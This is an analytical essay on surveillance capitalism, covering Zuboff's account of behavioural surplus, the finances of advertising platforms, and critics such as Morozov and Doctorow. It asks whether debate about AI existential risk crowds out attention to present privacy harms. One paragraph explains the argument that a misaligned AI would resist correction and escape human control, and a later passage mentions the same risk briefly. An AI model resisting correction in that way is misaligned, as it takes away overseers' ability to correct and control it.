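# Surveillance capitalism as a present harm, and whether AI safety debate crowds it out

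## Advertising-funded platforms, AI safety and the displacement claim

Surveillance capitalism is a business model in which companies record what people do, use the records to predict what those people will do next, and sell the predictions to other companies. Shoshana Zuboff, professor emerita at Harvard Business School, coined the term in 2014. In the Harvard Gazette's *High tech is watching you* (2019) she defined it as the one-sided claiming of private human experience "as free raw material for translation into behavioral data". Her first example was Google, which she says learned to collect more data about its users than its services needed and to turn the excess, which she calls "behavioural surplus", into something advertisers would buy.

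Other people, many of them AI researchers, worry mainly about what AI may do later, above all about systems that could outthink everyone. Some critics reply that this worry is itself harmful, because a newspaper, parliament or foundation that spends its time on runaway AI has less time for what Google, Meta and similar companies already do to their users. This is the displacement claim. Judging it requires some knowledge of how the platforms make money and what people mean by superintelligence.

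### How a free platform earns money

Advertisers pay for Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and Google Search, which are free to use. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $201.0 billion for 2025, of which $196.2 billion, about 98%, came from advertising. Its apps, which include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had an average of 3.58 billion daily users that December, so advertisers paid roughly $55 per daily user over the year. The share has hardly changed since. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that ads brought in $63.06 billion of Meta's $64.60 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also sells cloud computing, subscriptions and phones, but its *Form 10-K* for 2025, an annual report to US regulators, attributes more than 70% of revenue to online advertising.

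Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. Meta showed 12% more ads in 2025 than in 2024 and charged 9% more for each on average, which accounts for the 22% growth in its ad revenue (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22). An advertising-funded platform can show more ads by attracting more users, keeping them on the platform longer or fitting more ads into the same amount of time. It can also charge more for each ad if the ad is more likely to reach someone who will buy.

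Much online ad space is sold by automated auction. When someone opens a page, software offers the empty space for sale, advertisers' programs bid for it, and the winning ad appears. *From Precision to Perception* (2025), a study of how to match ads to web pages, puts the time available at about 100 milliseconds. In that time, the bidding programs must estimate what the space is worth, using information about the page or the person viewing it.

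In contextual advertising, the advertiser picks a subject, and the ad appears where someone is reading about that subject or searching for it. *Tracking Walls, Take-It-Or-Leave-It Choices, the GDPR, and the ePrivacy Regulation* (2025) gives the example of ads for wine on websites about wine. Nobody needs to know who the reader is. In behavioural advertising, an ad network, which places ads across many websites, keeps a profile of what each reader has done and what the company infers from it. The network can then show the wine ad to someone who probably drinks wine, even on a page about football or tax.

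Building profiles requires extensive data collection. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, studied nine large social media and video companies. The FTC's *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024) reports that many of the companies collected data about what people did elsewhere on the internet as well as on their own services, that some bought more from data brokers, and that the collection included people who had never signed up.

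Recommender systems choose what the user sees between the ads. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, defines a recommender system as any automated system that a platform uses "to suggest in its online interface specific information" or to set the order in which information appears (Council of the European Union, 2022). Facebook's feed and YouTube's list of what to watch next both qualify. In a typical design, the software gathers candidate items, scores each one and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top. Many platforms score items by engagement, meaning how likely the user is to click, watch, reply or stay.

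Personalisation means using data about a person to tailor content, advertisements, prices or answers to them. It often accompanies recommendation, but each can occur without the other. A newspaper that lists its most-read articles recommends the same ones to every visitor. A shop that emails a customer a discount based on past purchases personalises a price without ranking anything.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and who talks about them

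Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss, such as a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this wide definition. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, prefer to limit the term to extinction, because that is the outcome most of the AI debate is about. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. That is worth remembering when the paper assesses critics of such campaigns.)

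Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI could lead to disaster. In the first, people do the damage, for instance by using AI to design a pathogen, which doesn't require superintelligence. In the second, the AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests. The argument for taking this second possibility seriously is roughly that it is hard to specify exactly what people want a machine to do, so its goals may be slightly wrong. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources, so the system has a reason to resist correction. If it can also repeatedly improve its own design, it may become so much more capable than people that they cannot stop it.

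People from many backgrounds take part in the research, advocacy and policy debate about such catastrophes. Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark have written well-known books on the subject. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI unit, has called for an international body like the UN's climate panel. Technology executives, academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society signed the Center for AI Safety's short statement on extinction risk. Critics of the debate's focus include the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, and Nick Clegg, the former British deputy prime minister, who spoke as Meta's president of global affairs. Advertising-funded companies have had senior people on both sides.

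Many people who talk about superintelligence are selling it. In its results for the third quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) quoted its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, on progress "toward delivering personal superintelligence for everyone". If a newspaper covers that promise and drops a story on location tracking, AI safety researchers did not cause the shift in attention.

### What it would mean for attention to be displaced

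The displacement claim is that a harm gets less attention than it would have got if nobody had been discussing superintelligence. Nobody can observe how much attention it would have got in that case. The discussion could also have increased attention to the harm, if it made editors curious about AI companies in general and so about what those companies do with data.

Before-and-after figures alone cannot settle the displacement claim. A newspaper might run 40 stories on platform privacy in one year and 50 a few years later, but if it would have run 60 without the discussion of superintelligence, that discussion displaced ten. A fall from 40 to 30, on the other hand, might be entirely due to an election or a war. It also matters what would have replaced the superintelligence coverage, since the editor may well have given the space to chip exports or football rather than privacy.

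Critics tend to group present harms together, which makes the comparison even harder. Swoboda and colleagues give misinformation, privacy violations and algorithmic bias as typical examples. These subjects also compete with one another for attention, and evidence that algorithmic bias lost attention would reveal little about whether surveillance did.

Nor is attention a single quantity. It could run short in at least four places, each with its own kind of evidence:

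- individual concern, meaning how much ordinary people worry about a harm, which surveys and experiments can measure
- news coverage, which researchers can count in stories or front pages
- lawmaking, including hearings, bills and the effort that regulators put into enforcing existing law
- money, research and staff: who gets the grants, what scientists study, and where capable people go to work.

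Displacement in one of these places does not imply displacement in another, because the limits differ. Worry has no fixed limit, since a person can easily fear two things at once. A legislature's time is much closer to fixed, at least within a session. Money is somewhere in between. A foundation with a set technology budget has to choose, but a donor who gives only because of extinction risk takes nothing from privacy lawyers, because that donor would never have funded them. Even then, a privacy researcher may change fields to follow the new money, so a field can lose people while its funding holds steady.

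There is already some evidence that AI safety debate can crowd current harms out of policy agendas without reducing public concern about them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to stories of existential risk from AI grew more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can leave documented harms out of view. Both could be right, since a minister can move the best civil servants from data protection to a new AI safety office while voters remain as worried about their data as before.

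Conversely, the press can lose interest in a matter that regulators continue to pursue. In January 2026, amid heavy talk of superintelligence, Meta told investors that it had agreed with the European Commission on further changes to its "Less Personalized Ads" option. Regulators were clearly still working on the subject, but the announcement does not show whether they would have moved faster without that talk.

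### Separating the harm from the attention

People who argue about displacement often answer two questions at once: whether the harm is real, and whether talk of superintelligence reduces the attention it gets. Either claim can be true without the other. Platforms might do serious damage and still get as much scrutiny as they would have without that talk. Or the damage might be slight and the talk might have drawn journalists away from it anyway, in which case the public lost little. Showing that data extraction ruins lives therefore doesn't establish displacement. Privacy could also be in poor shape even if a survey found that concern about it was holding steady.

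People blame surveillance for many things that happen on platforms, but some of those things would happen anyway. *An assessment of the Commission's Proposal on Privacy and Electronic Communications* (2025) points out that commercial radio and free newspapers have relied on advertising for over a century without tracking individuals. Nobody would call those media harmless. A useful question about any alleged harm is therefore whether it would remain if the platform kept its advertising but used no personal profiles.

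Without profiles, a company that sells records of where people sleep at night would have nothing to sell, and the harm would disappear. Companies would still have most of their motive to build apps that people find hard to put down, since every extra minute of use means more ads to sell, although the apps might hold attention less well without data about their users. That harm comes mainly from the sale of people's time. Fraudulent ads are harder to classify. A swindler can buy space on a page about pensions without knowing anything about its readers, but profiles would help to find the people most likely to be deceived.

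This no-profile test has a partial counterpart in law. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* discusses, obliges very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system "which is not based on profiling". The European Parliament notes that very large search engines have the same duty. A platform could comply by offering a feed that shows every user the day's most popular posts. Article 38 covers only recommendations, so the platform could still use profiles to target ads.

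Getting rid of profiles would not stop every leak of personal information. An advertiser still learns something about a person who clicks its ad on a page about HIV treatment. *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025) accepts that contextual ads can, in the worst case, have the same problems as behavioural ones, but still strongly prefers contextual ads.

The platform in the test would also earn less than the real one. Alphabet warns investors about technologies that "affect our ability to personalize ads", and *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) cites research that suggests why. A 2020 estimate is that people who opt out of behavioural advertising bring in 52% less revenue than people who allow it. Work from 2024 found that affected firms lost between 8% and 40% of revenue after Apple made iPhone apps ask permission before tracking their users. A platform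 that lost so much might show more ads or start to charge, and its users would notice.

But these figures probably overstate the effect of removing profiles everywhere. When one person opts out, advertisers can spend their money on someone else who still has a profile, which they couldn't do if nobody had one. Some of the money might also go back to publishers. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) explains that advertisers can now follow readers of *The New York Times* to cheaper websites and reach them there. Without profiles, the surest way to reach those readers would be to buy space in the newspaper.

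## Zuboff's account of how behavioural data is taken and sold

In its early years, Google sold advertising without user profiles. Advertisers chose which search terms their ads would appear beside. Zuboff's theory begins with how Google moved away from this between 2000 and 2004, and most of her later work is about what followed.

### Google from 2000 to 2004

Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, reports that Google at first treated its logs of how people searched as waste and stored them carelessly. It then realised that the logs could improve its search engine. For example, if most people who typed "jaguar" skipped the first result and clicked the third, the third could move up. All the data users contributed went into improving search for them. Zuboff calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle" and does not object to it.

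The search engine made no money, however. According to Zuboff (2022) in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, Google had planned to sell licences for it to other companies. When the dot-com boom collapsed, Google's investors threatened to leave. The company turned to advertising, and its data scientists found that the logs held more behavioural data than the search engine needed. They could use this "behavioural surplus" to predict the click-through rate, the share of people shown an ad who click on it.

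A made-up example shows what such a prediction is worth. Suppose an advertiser pays $2 for each click. If 1% of viewers click, a thousand views bring 10 clicks and $20. If Google uses its logs to place the ad better and 3% click, they bring 30 clicks and $60. Google triples its income with the same number of users and ads. The predictions also help it choose between advertisers. An advertiser might offer $5 a click for an ad that only 0.2% of viewers will click. That ad would bring in $10 per thousand views, half what the $2 ad earns at 1%.

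Google's revenue rose 3,590%, from $86 million in 2001 to $3.2 billion in 2004. Outsiders learned this only when Google went public that year. In *Caveat Usor*, a book chapter that develops her theory, Zuboff calls the increase the "surveillance dividend". This attributes the whole increase to the data, but Google also had more users and advertisers by 2004, and total revenue does not show how much came from better predictions.

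Zuboff believes the secrecy was deliberate. She cites a memoir by Douglas Edwards, a former Google executive, who recalled that the co-founder Larry Page opposed anything that might "stir the privacy pot and endanger our ability to gather data". Page even had doubts about a screen in the lobby that displayed people's searches as they came in. Zuboff also quotes a 2003 patent application on building user profiles, which describes how software could deduce facts that people had left out "because of privacy considerations".

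The patent application describes a use of data that depends on personal profiles, unlike the early use of the logs. Google can predict which ad will do well beside a search for "hiking boots" from the pooled records of many searches, but it needs a profile to work out that a particular person is probably pregnant and choose ads to suit her. Zuboff counts the data behind both as behavioural surplus, but most of what alarms her depends on profiles.

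### From experience to a market in predictions

Zuboff generalises Google's discovery into a sequence that begins with an experience, such as a walk home. A phone converts part of the walk, such as the route and pace, into behavioural data. A map app needs some of that data to give directions, and the rest is surplus. Machine-learning software, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, uses the surplus to estimate what the walker will do next. Companies buy these estimates, which Zuboff calls "prediction products", in what she calls "behavioural futures markets".

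Zuboff writes that predictions can draw on signals as small as the exclamation marks in a post, the colour saturation of a photo or the stoop of someone's shoulders. In 2016, Facebook said its machine-learning system made more than six million predictions per second.

Zuboff uses this sequence in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, a chapter of her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, to explain how Google can say that it does not sell personal data. Google keeps the data and sells the predictions. "Futures" is a loose metaphor here, since an advertiser usually buys the chance to show Anna an ad, not a written prediction that she will buy boots on Friday. The platform's estimate of whether she will click helps determine what that chance is worth.

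Some of these markets also spread the data itself. Zuboff cites research by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties on automated auctions for ad space. In these auctions, software sends details about a user to companies that might bid, so the companies that lose also receive them. The auctions sent out the average American's online activity and location 747 times a day, and the average European's 376 times. The industry's list of categories for describing people included "Incontinence" and "Panic/Anxiety Disorders".

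In her 2019 article, Zuboff compares users to raw material, rejecting the common saying that if a service is free, you are the product. She borrows the comparison from the historian Karl Polanyi, who described how earlier capitalism turned human life into labour and nature into land. She argues that surveillance capitalism has done the same to private experience.

This leaves users with little leverage. A carmaker needs the public to buy its cars and work in its factories, so customers can boycott it and workers can strike. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked at $225 billion. Google was worth $532 billion at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000. Its paying customers were mostly advertisers, so most people who used its search engine could not strike or boycott it as customers. They could stop using it, but Zuboff thinks this is barely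 a choice when work, school and friendships all depend on the same few services.

The method spread to Facebook in 2008, when Mark Zuckerberg hired Sheryl Sandberg, Google's head of global online advertising. A decade later Jim Hackett, then chief executive of Ford, described the 100 million people in Ford vehicles as a source of data. He noted that Ford's lending business already knew what its customers earned, where they worked and whether they were married. Hackett was describing an ambition, so the example is better evidence of what investors wanted to hear than of what Ford had done. Zuboff uses it to show that surveillance capitalism is an economic logic any company can adopt, and that advertising was only its first use.

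### Why prediction turns into steering

Companies that sell predictions compete on accuracy, and Zuboff describes how this pushes them to collect more data, which gives them economies of scale. They also want more kinds of data, which she calls economies of scope, so they move from the web into kitchens and cars and then into voices and facial expressions. Eventually they find that the surest way to predict what people will do is to get them to do it. She calls this advantage "economies of action".

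The example of the $2 click shows why this is plausible. The rise from 1% to 3% could come from finding people who already wanted the product or from persuading people who would otherwise have scrolled past. Google earns $60 either way, so it has no financial reason to care which happened. If persuasion is cheaper than better guessing, a company that refuses to persuade will lose business to one that is willing to.

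Zuboff discusses a service called "loyalty prediction", which is described in a leaked Facebook document from 2018. The service identified people who were "at risk" of switching to another brand, and an advertiser paid for this forecast so that it could reach them first and try to prevent the switch.

Zuboff's best-known examples are Facebook's experiments on its own users. One, on 61 million people, tested whether cues on Facebook pages could get them to vote in the 2010 US midterm elections. Another tested whether the company could make people feel happier or sadder by changing what they saw from others. The researchers published the results in 2012 and 2014 and concluded that Facebook could influence both voting and emotions. They wrote that emotions could pass between users "without their awareness". This troubles Zuboff most, because people cannot resist an influence they haven't noticed.

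The experiments are good evidence that Facebook could shift averages across huge groups, but much weaker evidence that it could determine what any one person does. A study of 61 million people can detect an effect far too small for any of them to notice. For reasons like this, some critics think Zuboff overstates the power of behavioural data.

Pokémon Go applied the idea to physical places. Players walk around real streets to catch creatures that appear on their phones. The game was made by Niantic Labs, which began inside Google. Businesses paid for "footfall", meaning visits from players, much as advertisers pay for clicks. In Zuboff's account, Niantic herded players towards McDonald's, Starbucks and local pizza places while they thought they were hunting creatures.

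Niantic clearly makes money by moving people about, though how much the players' data contributed is less clear. The company had to know where players were, but it could have put the same creature outside the same restaurant for everybody without knowing who they were.

A case from Australia fits the theory better. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a confidential document that two Facebook executives had written for advertisers, covering 6.4 million students and young workers in Australia and New Zealand. It described how Facebook could detect when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless" and might need a confidence boost. Facebook denied the practices, but Antonio Garcia-Martinez, a former Facebook product manager, wrote that they were routine. If he was right, steering these users depended on knowing the moods of particular people, so an advertiser without access to profiles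 could not have done it.

### Instrumentarian power and epistemic inequality

Zuboff calls the ability to shape behaviour in this way "instrumentarian power". In her 2019 article, the name refers to the instruments, such as phones, sensors and software, that record and influence what people do. It also refers to the people themselves, whom companies use as instruments for somebody else's profit.

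Zuboff contrasts instrumentarian power with totalitarianism. A totalitarian state uses violence and wants people to believe in its ideology, whereas a company with instrumentarian power doesn't care what people believe as long as they keep producing data and do what its customers are paying for. She calls this "radical indifference". In 2019 she warned that talk of digital totalitarianism made the new power harder to understand and resist. The headline of her July 2026 essay in the Spanish newspaper El País nevertheless refers to "Big Tech's totalitarians-for-profit". An editor may have written it, but if the phrase is hers, she has given up a distinction she once thought essential.

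The power comes from knowing more than the other side. Zuboff calls this imbalance "epistemic inequality" and defines it as "unequal access to learning imposed by hidden mechanisms" for capturing and analysing information. A Facebook user can read the posts, photos and comments on the site, but cannot read Facebook's second record, which contains what it has inferred about the user from that activity. Zuboff calls this record the "shadow text".

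Zuboff asks three things about any such arrangement: who knows, who decides who knows, and who decides who decides. Her example is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer who lost his home to foreclosure. Years later, a search for his name still brought up the notice. In 2014 the European Court of Justice ruled in his favour and recognised a "right to be forgotten". Google's Eric Schmidt said the court had struck the wrong balance between that right and the public's right to know. Zuboff thinks he misdescribed the dispute. In her view, both sides were claiming a right to know about Costeja González's past, and the court moved some of that right from Google back to him.

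Similarly, Zuboff says that companies have redistributed privacy, although people usually say they have eroded it. In her account, Google keeps its own methods very private while it decides what to learn about everybody else.

### What she counts as the harm

Suppose a platform works out that a man is lonely and shows him an ad for a dating service. He joins, meets someone and is glad he did. The subscription was cheap and his health is fine. On Zuboff's account, the company has still wronged him because it took information about him without asking, used it to steer him, and knows things about him that he cannot find out.

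Zuboff calls the taking of this data theft. Companies reply that users agreed to it, but she cites a study of Google's Nest thermostat by two University of London scholars. They found that a buyer who used the devices and apps that connect to the thermostat would need to review nearly a thousand contracts. Anyone who refused Nest's terms would lose the updates that keep the thermostat safe and reliable. The FTC has also reported that social media companies collected data about people who had not signed up, and who therefore had no terms to refuse.

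Zuboff also relies on opinion polls. In 46 of 48 prominent surveys on privacy in the US and Europe between 2008 and 2016, substantial majorities favoured more privacy and more control over personal data. In a 2015 survey, 91% of respondents disagreed that a discount was a fair exchange for collecting their data without their knowledge. Companies point out that people keep using the services. Zuboff answers that most have no comparable alternative and don't know how companies collect and use their data.

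The polls support Zuboff's claim about consent. They do not show that anyone's life got worse, but taking something without consent is theft even if the owner never misses it.

Zuboff's claim about autonomy is easier to test and could turn out to be false. She argues that people need to be aware of their own thoughts to govern themselves, and that companies profit by getting around that awareness. But if targeted ads barely change what people do, companies have taken very little autonomy, whatever they intended. They would still have collected the data without proper consent and would still hold records that their users cannot see. Someone can therefore doubt that targeting changes behaviour and still agree with much of her account.

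### The four stages in the 2022 paper

Zuboff makes a larger claim in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?* (2022), where she argues that the industry has developed in four stages, each of which makes the next possible. At every stage, companies find a new way to make money, take over a power that she thinks should belong to citizens or their governments, and harm society in the process.

| Stage | What companies do | Power they gain | Harm to society |
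|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behaviour becomes a commodity | Secretly collect data about people on a massive scale | Deciding who may know what about a person | Loss of privacy, and a flood of false information |
| 2. Knowledge becomes concentrated | Gather the computing power and expertise needed to learn from the data | Authority over knowledge | Epistemic inequality |
| 3. Remote steering | Use what they have learned to influence behaviour | Governing how individuals and groups behave | Artificially constructed reality |
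| 4. Systemic dominance | Control infrastructure that governments need | Governing the governments | Weaker social ties |

Zuboff uses Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as her example of remote steering and the pandemic as her example of systemic dominance. In her view, Apple and Google used their control of digital infrastructure during the pandemic to impose their will on governments desperate to fight the virus.

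Zuboff uses the stages to argue that problems which look separate have one cause. Her most detailed example is disinformation. A company that depends on data wants as much of it as possible, and checking whether posts are true would slow its collection, so the company builds systems that treat every message alike. She traces this idea to Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon set aside what messages mean so that engineers could concentrate on sending them accurately. Zuboff argues that this was sensible for telephone lines but is disastrous for a network on which billions of people get their news. According to a 2021 study she cites, false stories also attract more engagement, which gives companies more data for the predictions they sell.

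Her evidence for the effect on democracy is thinner. She notes that the share of the world's population living in autocracies rose from 48% to 68% between 2010 and 2020, and calls disinformation on social media, mainly Facebook, a key mechanism. But that share can jump when a single large country changes category. India has nearly a fifth of the world's population, so it could account for most of the 20-point rise.

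The reasoning also has a gap. A company that sold ads without profiles would still want people to stay on its platform longer, and would still have little reason to care whether the posts that kept them there were true. Ending secret data collection would directly address the loss of privacy, but it might do much less about false news.

### Artificial intelligence and the displacement claim

AI has been part of Zuboff's theory for years. In *Caveat Usor* she describes it as the factory where companies turn behavioural data into predictions. The headline of her December 2025 interview in El País gives her current position, that AI is "surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand".

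Zuboff does not make the displacement claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, in the 2019 article, *Caveat Usor*, or the 2022 paper. The "existential threat" in the 2022 paper is the one that democracy poses to surveillance capitalism.

Zuboff writes that people too often treat "control over AI" and disinformation as distinct crises, each with its own specialists, when both come from the same business. Her objection would apply as much to a privacy lawyer who ignored AI as to an AI researcher who ignored privacy. In 2019 she also accused companies of presenting commercial decisions as technical necessities. Schmidt, for example, had said that search engines retain people's data, as though no company had decided that they should. A critic could naturally extend this argument to say that talk of superintelligence makes AI look like a force of nature and hides the people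 who are choosing to build it.

Her position on AI explains why companies that already had huge stores of data and computing power were well placed to build AI, and it raises the question of whom the systems will serve. It is less clear whether subscription chatbots are part of surveillance capitalism. Many AI safety researchers worry about a system that pursues the wrong goals and resists correction. Her account does not deal with this danger, which could come from a laboratory that had never sold an ad.

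Zuboff has not yet published a book on AI. The 2025 Russian volume of hers that Pobedonostsev reviewed in *The Anti-Democratic Counterrevolution of Surveillance Capitalism* shares its title with the 2022 paper and continues that argument. Her next book in English is still untitled. A bookseller's listing (Zuboff, 2026) gave its publication date as 24 September 2026, and her publisher's later listing (Zuboff, 2027) gives 18 March 2027. The publisher's description is about surveillance capitalism and democracy and does not mention AI.

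### Why she wants abolition

Zuboff wants to end the platforms' business altogether, whereas most proposals would limit what they do with data or make them smaller. According to the summary above her July 2026 essay in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy* (Zuboff, 2026), society must abolish a business practice that does unacceptable harm to people, as it did with child labour and slavery. The essay opens in November 2019, when Ursula von der Leyen, soon to lead the European Commission, presented Zuboff with an award in Berlin and promised that new technologies would "never mean new values". Zuboff recalls that Europe then looked like the only power able to stop the slide.

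Some reformers propose a milder remedy, in which people would own their data and could refuse to share it or charge for it. Zuboff rejects this, comparing it to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory. She also argues that ownership would cover only the data people knowingly handed over, not what companies inferred from it, and that the poor would be the ones who sold. In 2019 contractors for Google offered homeless people in Atlanta $5 gift cards for scans of their faces, which she takes as a sign of what such a market would look like.

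Zuboff doesn't expect much from breaking up the largest companies either. It could help with some competition problems, but several smaller companies might collect the same data, perhaps more efficiently.

Zuboff is probably too quick to dismiss regulation. The figures she cites from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties show Europeans' data being sent out about half as often as Americans', and Europe has much stricter laws. She reads this as proof that law can reduce the practice without ending it. The difference may have other causes, such as a smaller advertising market. But if law is responsible for even part of it, regulation has prevented a great many exposures of Europeans' data.

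Zuboff proposes two measures. New rights would let people decide whether any part of their lives becomes data, so a company could not scan a face in the street and then argue about who owns the scan. A ban on trade in "human futures" would remove the reason to collect so much data. She points out that such a ban has precedent, since societies already forbid markets in organs, babies and slaves.

It is hard to say exactly what the ban would cover. Zuboff describes the click-through rate as the first successful prediction product. But a website that sells space for wine ads beside an article about wine may also estimate how many readers will click, and it can do so without knowing who they are. A ban on every sale that relies on a forecast of human behaviour would apply to that website and probably to the free newspaper too, since both charge advertisers for an audience they expect to have.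 If the ban covered only forecasts about identifiable people, it would come close to a ban on behavioural advertising, and contextual advertising could continue.

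## Critics who say Zuboff overstates the power of behavioural data

Most of Zuboff's critics accept that platforms collect enormous amounts of data but disagree with her about what a company can do with it. Evgeny Morozov, who writes about the politics of technology, thinks she has mistaken ordinary competition for a new kind of capitalism. Cory Doctorow, a writer and digital rights activist, thinks the platforms get their power from monopoly and that Zuboff has believed their sales pitch. Economists who defend targeted advertising think it works fairly well and that the public gains from it.

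How much a company can use personal data to change people's behaviour is partly a factual question, and researchers have run some very large experiments that bear on it.

### Morozov on profit

In *Capitalism's New Clothes*, a long review of Zuboff's book, Morozov (2019) called her early articles on the subject "remarkably prescient". He complained that the book has too much about surveillance and too little about capitalism.

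cristobalrn (2021), in *Capitalism’s new clothes*, a detailed Spanish synopsis of the review, sets out three claims that Morozov finds in the book. The modest one is that Google and Facebook are fighting over data and that their users' autonomy suffers as a result. Morozov doubts that anyone needs 700 pages to say so. The ambitious one is that surveillance capitalism has become the dominant form of capitalism, so that companies must now follow its rules to survive. He thinks Zuboff asserts this without proving it, and that when she runs short of proof she falls back on a circular claim, that surveillance capitalists extract data because surveillance capitalism requires it.

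Morozov's simpler explanation is that technology companies, like all companies, want to stay profitable in the long run. In his account, they do this by growing faster than their rivals, pushing costs onto other people and using political influence. They collect data and try to change behaviour where this helps.

One of his examples is Uber, which did not depend on advertising and for years lost billions of dollars while investors such as SoftBank kept funding it. It is hard to believe that they were paying for records of taxi rides. They were betting that Uber would outlast its competitors. Amazon poses a different problem for Zuboff. It uses records from its Kindle e-readers both to recommend books, which her theory treats as benign, and to sell advertising, which is where the trouble starts in her theory. Amazon has no reason to care about the distinction if both uses bring in money.

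Morozov's theory also implies that profit-seeking companies would drop advertising once cloud computing or AI paid better. Seven years later, this has happened only in part. Alphabet gets nearly 30% of its revenue from sources other than advertising, but Meta still gets almost all of its revenue from ads.

The weakness of Morozov's explanation is that the pursuit of profit can account for nearly anything a company does. Zuboff's account of companies competing to make better predictions explains why Google wants to know where people sleep but a cement manufacturer doesn't, and Morozov's does not. The two theories fit together quite well if his explains the motive and hers describes what it leads to in one line of business, but Zuboff would have to give up the claim that this line of business now governs all the others.

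That claim looks doubtful for another reason. Rob Lucas, a critic on the left, observes in *The Surveillance Business* that Google and Facebook depend on advertising, which is a cost to the companies that buy it. The platforms' income is therefore limited by what sellers of shoes and cars can afford to spend. The amount of certainty a platform could sell is also limited. Suppose a household has $100 left at the end of the month, and two shops have each paid a platform for a guaranteed sale of $80. The platform cannot deliver both sales, because the household can afford only one.

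Lucas also objects to Zuboff's vocabulary. A person whose phone records a walk has still had the walk, so it is odd to call it stolen. He adds that no identifiable portion of the data is left over as "surplus", because Google can use the same log to improve its search results and to place ads. Lucas is right that the difference lies in how a company uses data, not in how much it has. His point about theft is weaker, because someone who secretly reads another person's diary takes nothing away either, and most people would still call that wrong.

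Other critics question how new any of this is. Broca (2019), in *Surveil and Predict*, quotes Edward Bernays, the founder of modern public relations, who in 1928 described consumers acting "as if actuated by the pressure of a button". Companies have wanted this kind of control for a century, so the important question is whether they now have it. Broca thinks Zuboff relied too much on people with an interest in saying they do. One venture started by Alex Pentland, a researcher at MIT, boasted that it could "explain and predict any sort of human behavior". Zuboff treated such claims as a description of the industry, but Broca thinks they are the kind of thing people say to attract investors.

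Morozov also argues that Zuboff draws scrutiny away from work and ownership and towards the treatment of users. He asks why customers overheard by Amazon's Alexa should worry us more than the workers in Amazon's warehouses. Like any claim that one issue crowds out another, this needs proof, in this case that people who read about Alexa would otherwise have read about warehouses.

### Doctorow on monopoly and the sales pitch

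Doctorow (2020), in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, shares Zuboff's alarm about the platforms but thinks she is wrong about the source of their power. In his view, she sensibly distrusts almost everything they say about themselves but believes what they tell advertisers. Their enormous sales don't prove that the product works, because advertisers may be deluded or have nowhere else to go.

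Doctorow separates finding people from persuading them. A company that sells nappies does well to advertise near a maternity ward, since many people there will soon need them. A platform can do this far more precisely, using what people read, search for and buy. Doctorow calls this "seriously creepy", but the parents wanted nappies anyway. Similarly, a politician who campaigns against corrupt banks can look for voters struggling with debt, and most of them won't need much convincing.

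He thinks that finding people can be harmful. It helps fraudsters reach desperate people. It also helps racists, who are scattered across a country and would struggle to find anyone willing to rent them a billboard. Online, they can show an ad just to people who are likely to welcome it.

Doctorow accepts that some techniques, such as a countdown timer on a checkout page, get round people's judgement, but he argues that their effect wears off. His example is Zynga, the company behind the game *FarmVille*, which seemed irresistible around 2009 but had lost half its users by 2013, two years after its peak. A minority of people never adapt, as with slot machines. He thinks they deserve protection but does not regard their vulnerability as a threat to society.

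Zuboff infers from how much data companies want that the data must be very powerful. Doctorow suggests another explanation, that data may go out of date quickly, so companies have to keep collecting more just to stay where they are. Companies' demand for data is not enough to show who is right.

Doctorow attributes the platforms' power to their dominance. In 2020 Google handled more than 86% of web searches. If it put a wrong figure for the length of the Brooklyn Bridge at the top of its results, many people would believe it, whether or not Google knew anything about them. A company would keep this power even if it stopped profiling its users. In a summary that Boing Boing (2020) republished, Doctorow adds the example of Apple, which alone decides what apps iPhones can run. The Chinese government therefore only had to order Apple to remove the apps that gave people privacy from the state.

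Doctorow therefore wants to break up the largest companies. Zuboff objects that several smaller ones would collect the same data. Doctorow could answer that smaller companies would be easier to regulate, because four or five very profitable firms can agree on what they want from government and pay for it, and the people qualified to regulate them have often worked for them.

Doctorow goes too far, though, when he writes that monopoly is the cause and surveillance capitalism the effect. Data brokers compete with one another and still trade in personal information. Bruce Schneier, a security expert who read both Zuboff and Doctorow, concluded in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that surveillance and monopoly are both to blame. Doctorow is closer to Schneier's view than his slogans suggest, because he also fears that someone will use the platforms' files on people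 to silence political opponents.

He has since offered a reason for technology companies to oversell their products, in a September 2026 talk at Harvard described in *Digital life doesn’t have to be this way* (Larkin, 2026). Shares in a mature company usually cost 10 to 20 times its yearly earnings per share, but investors pay about twice that for technology companies they expect to take over another industry. These companies pay many of their best staff partly in shares, so they have a lot riding on whether people believe their promises. This is a good reason to distrust a company's claims about its ads or its AI. But companies have the same incentive to praise products that work, so finding out whether a product works still requires measuring its effects.

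### The economic defence

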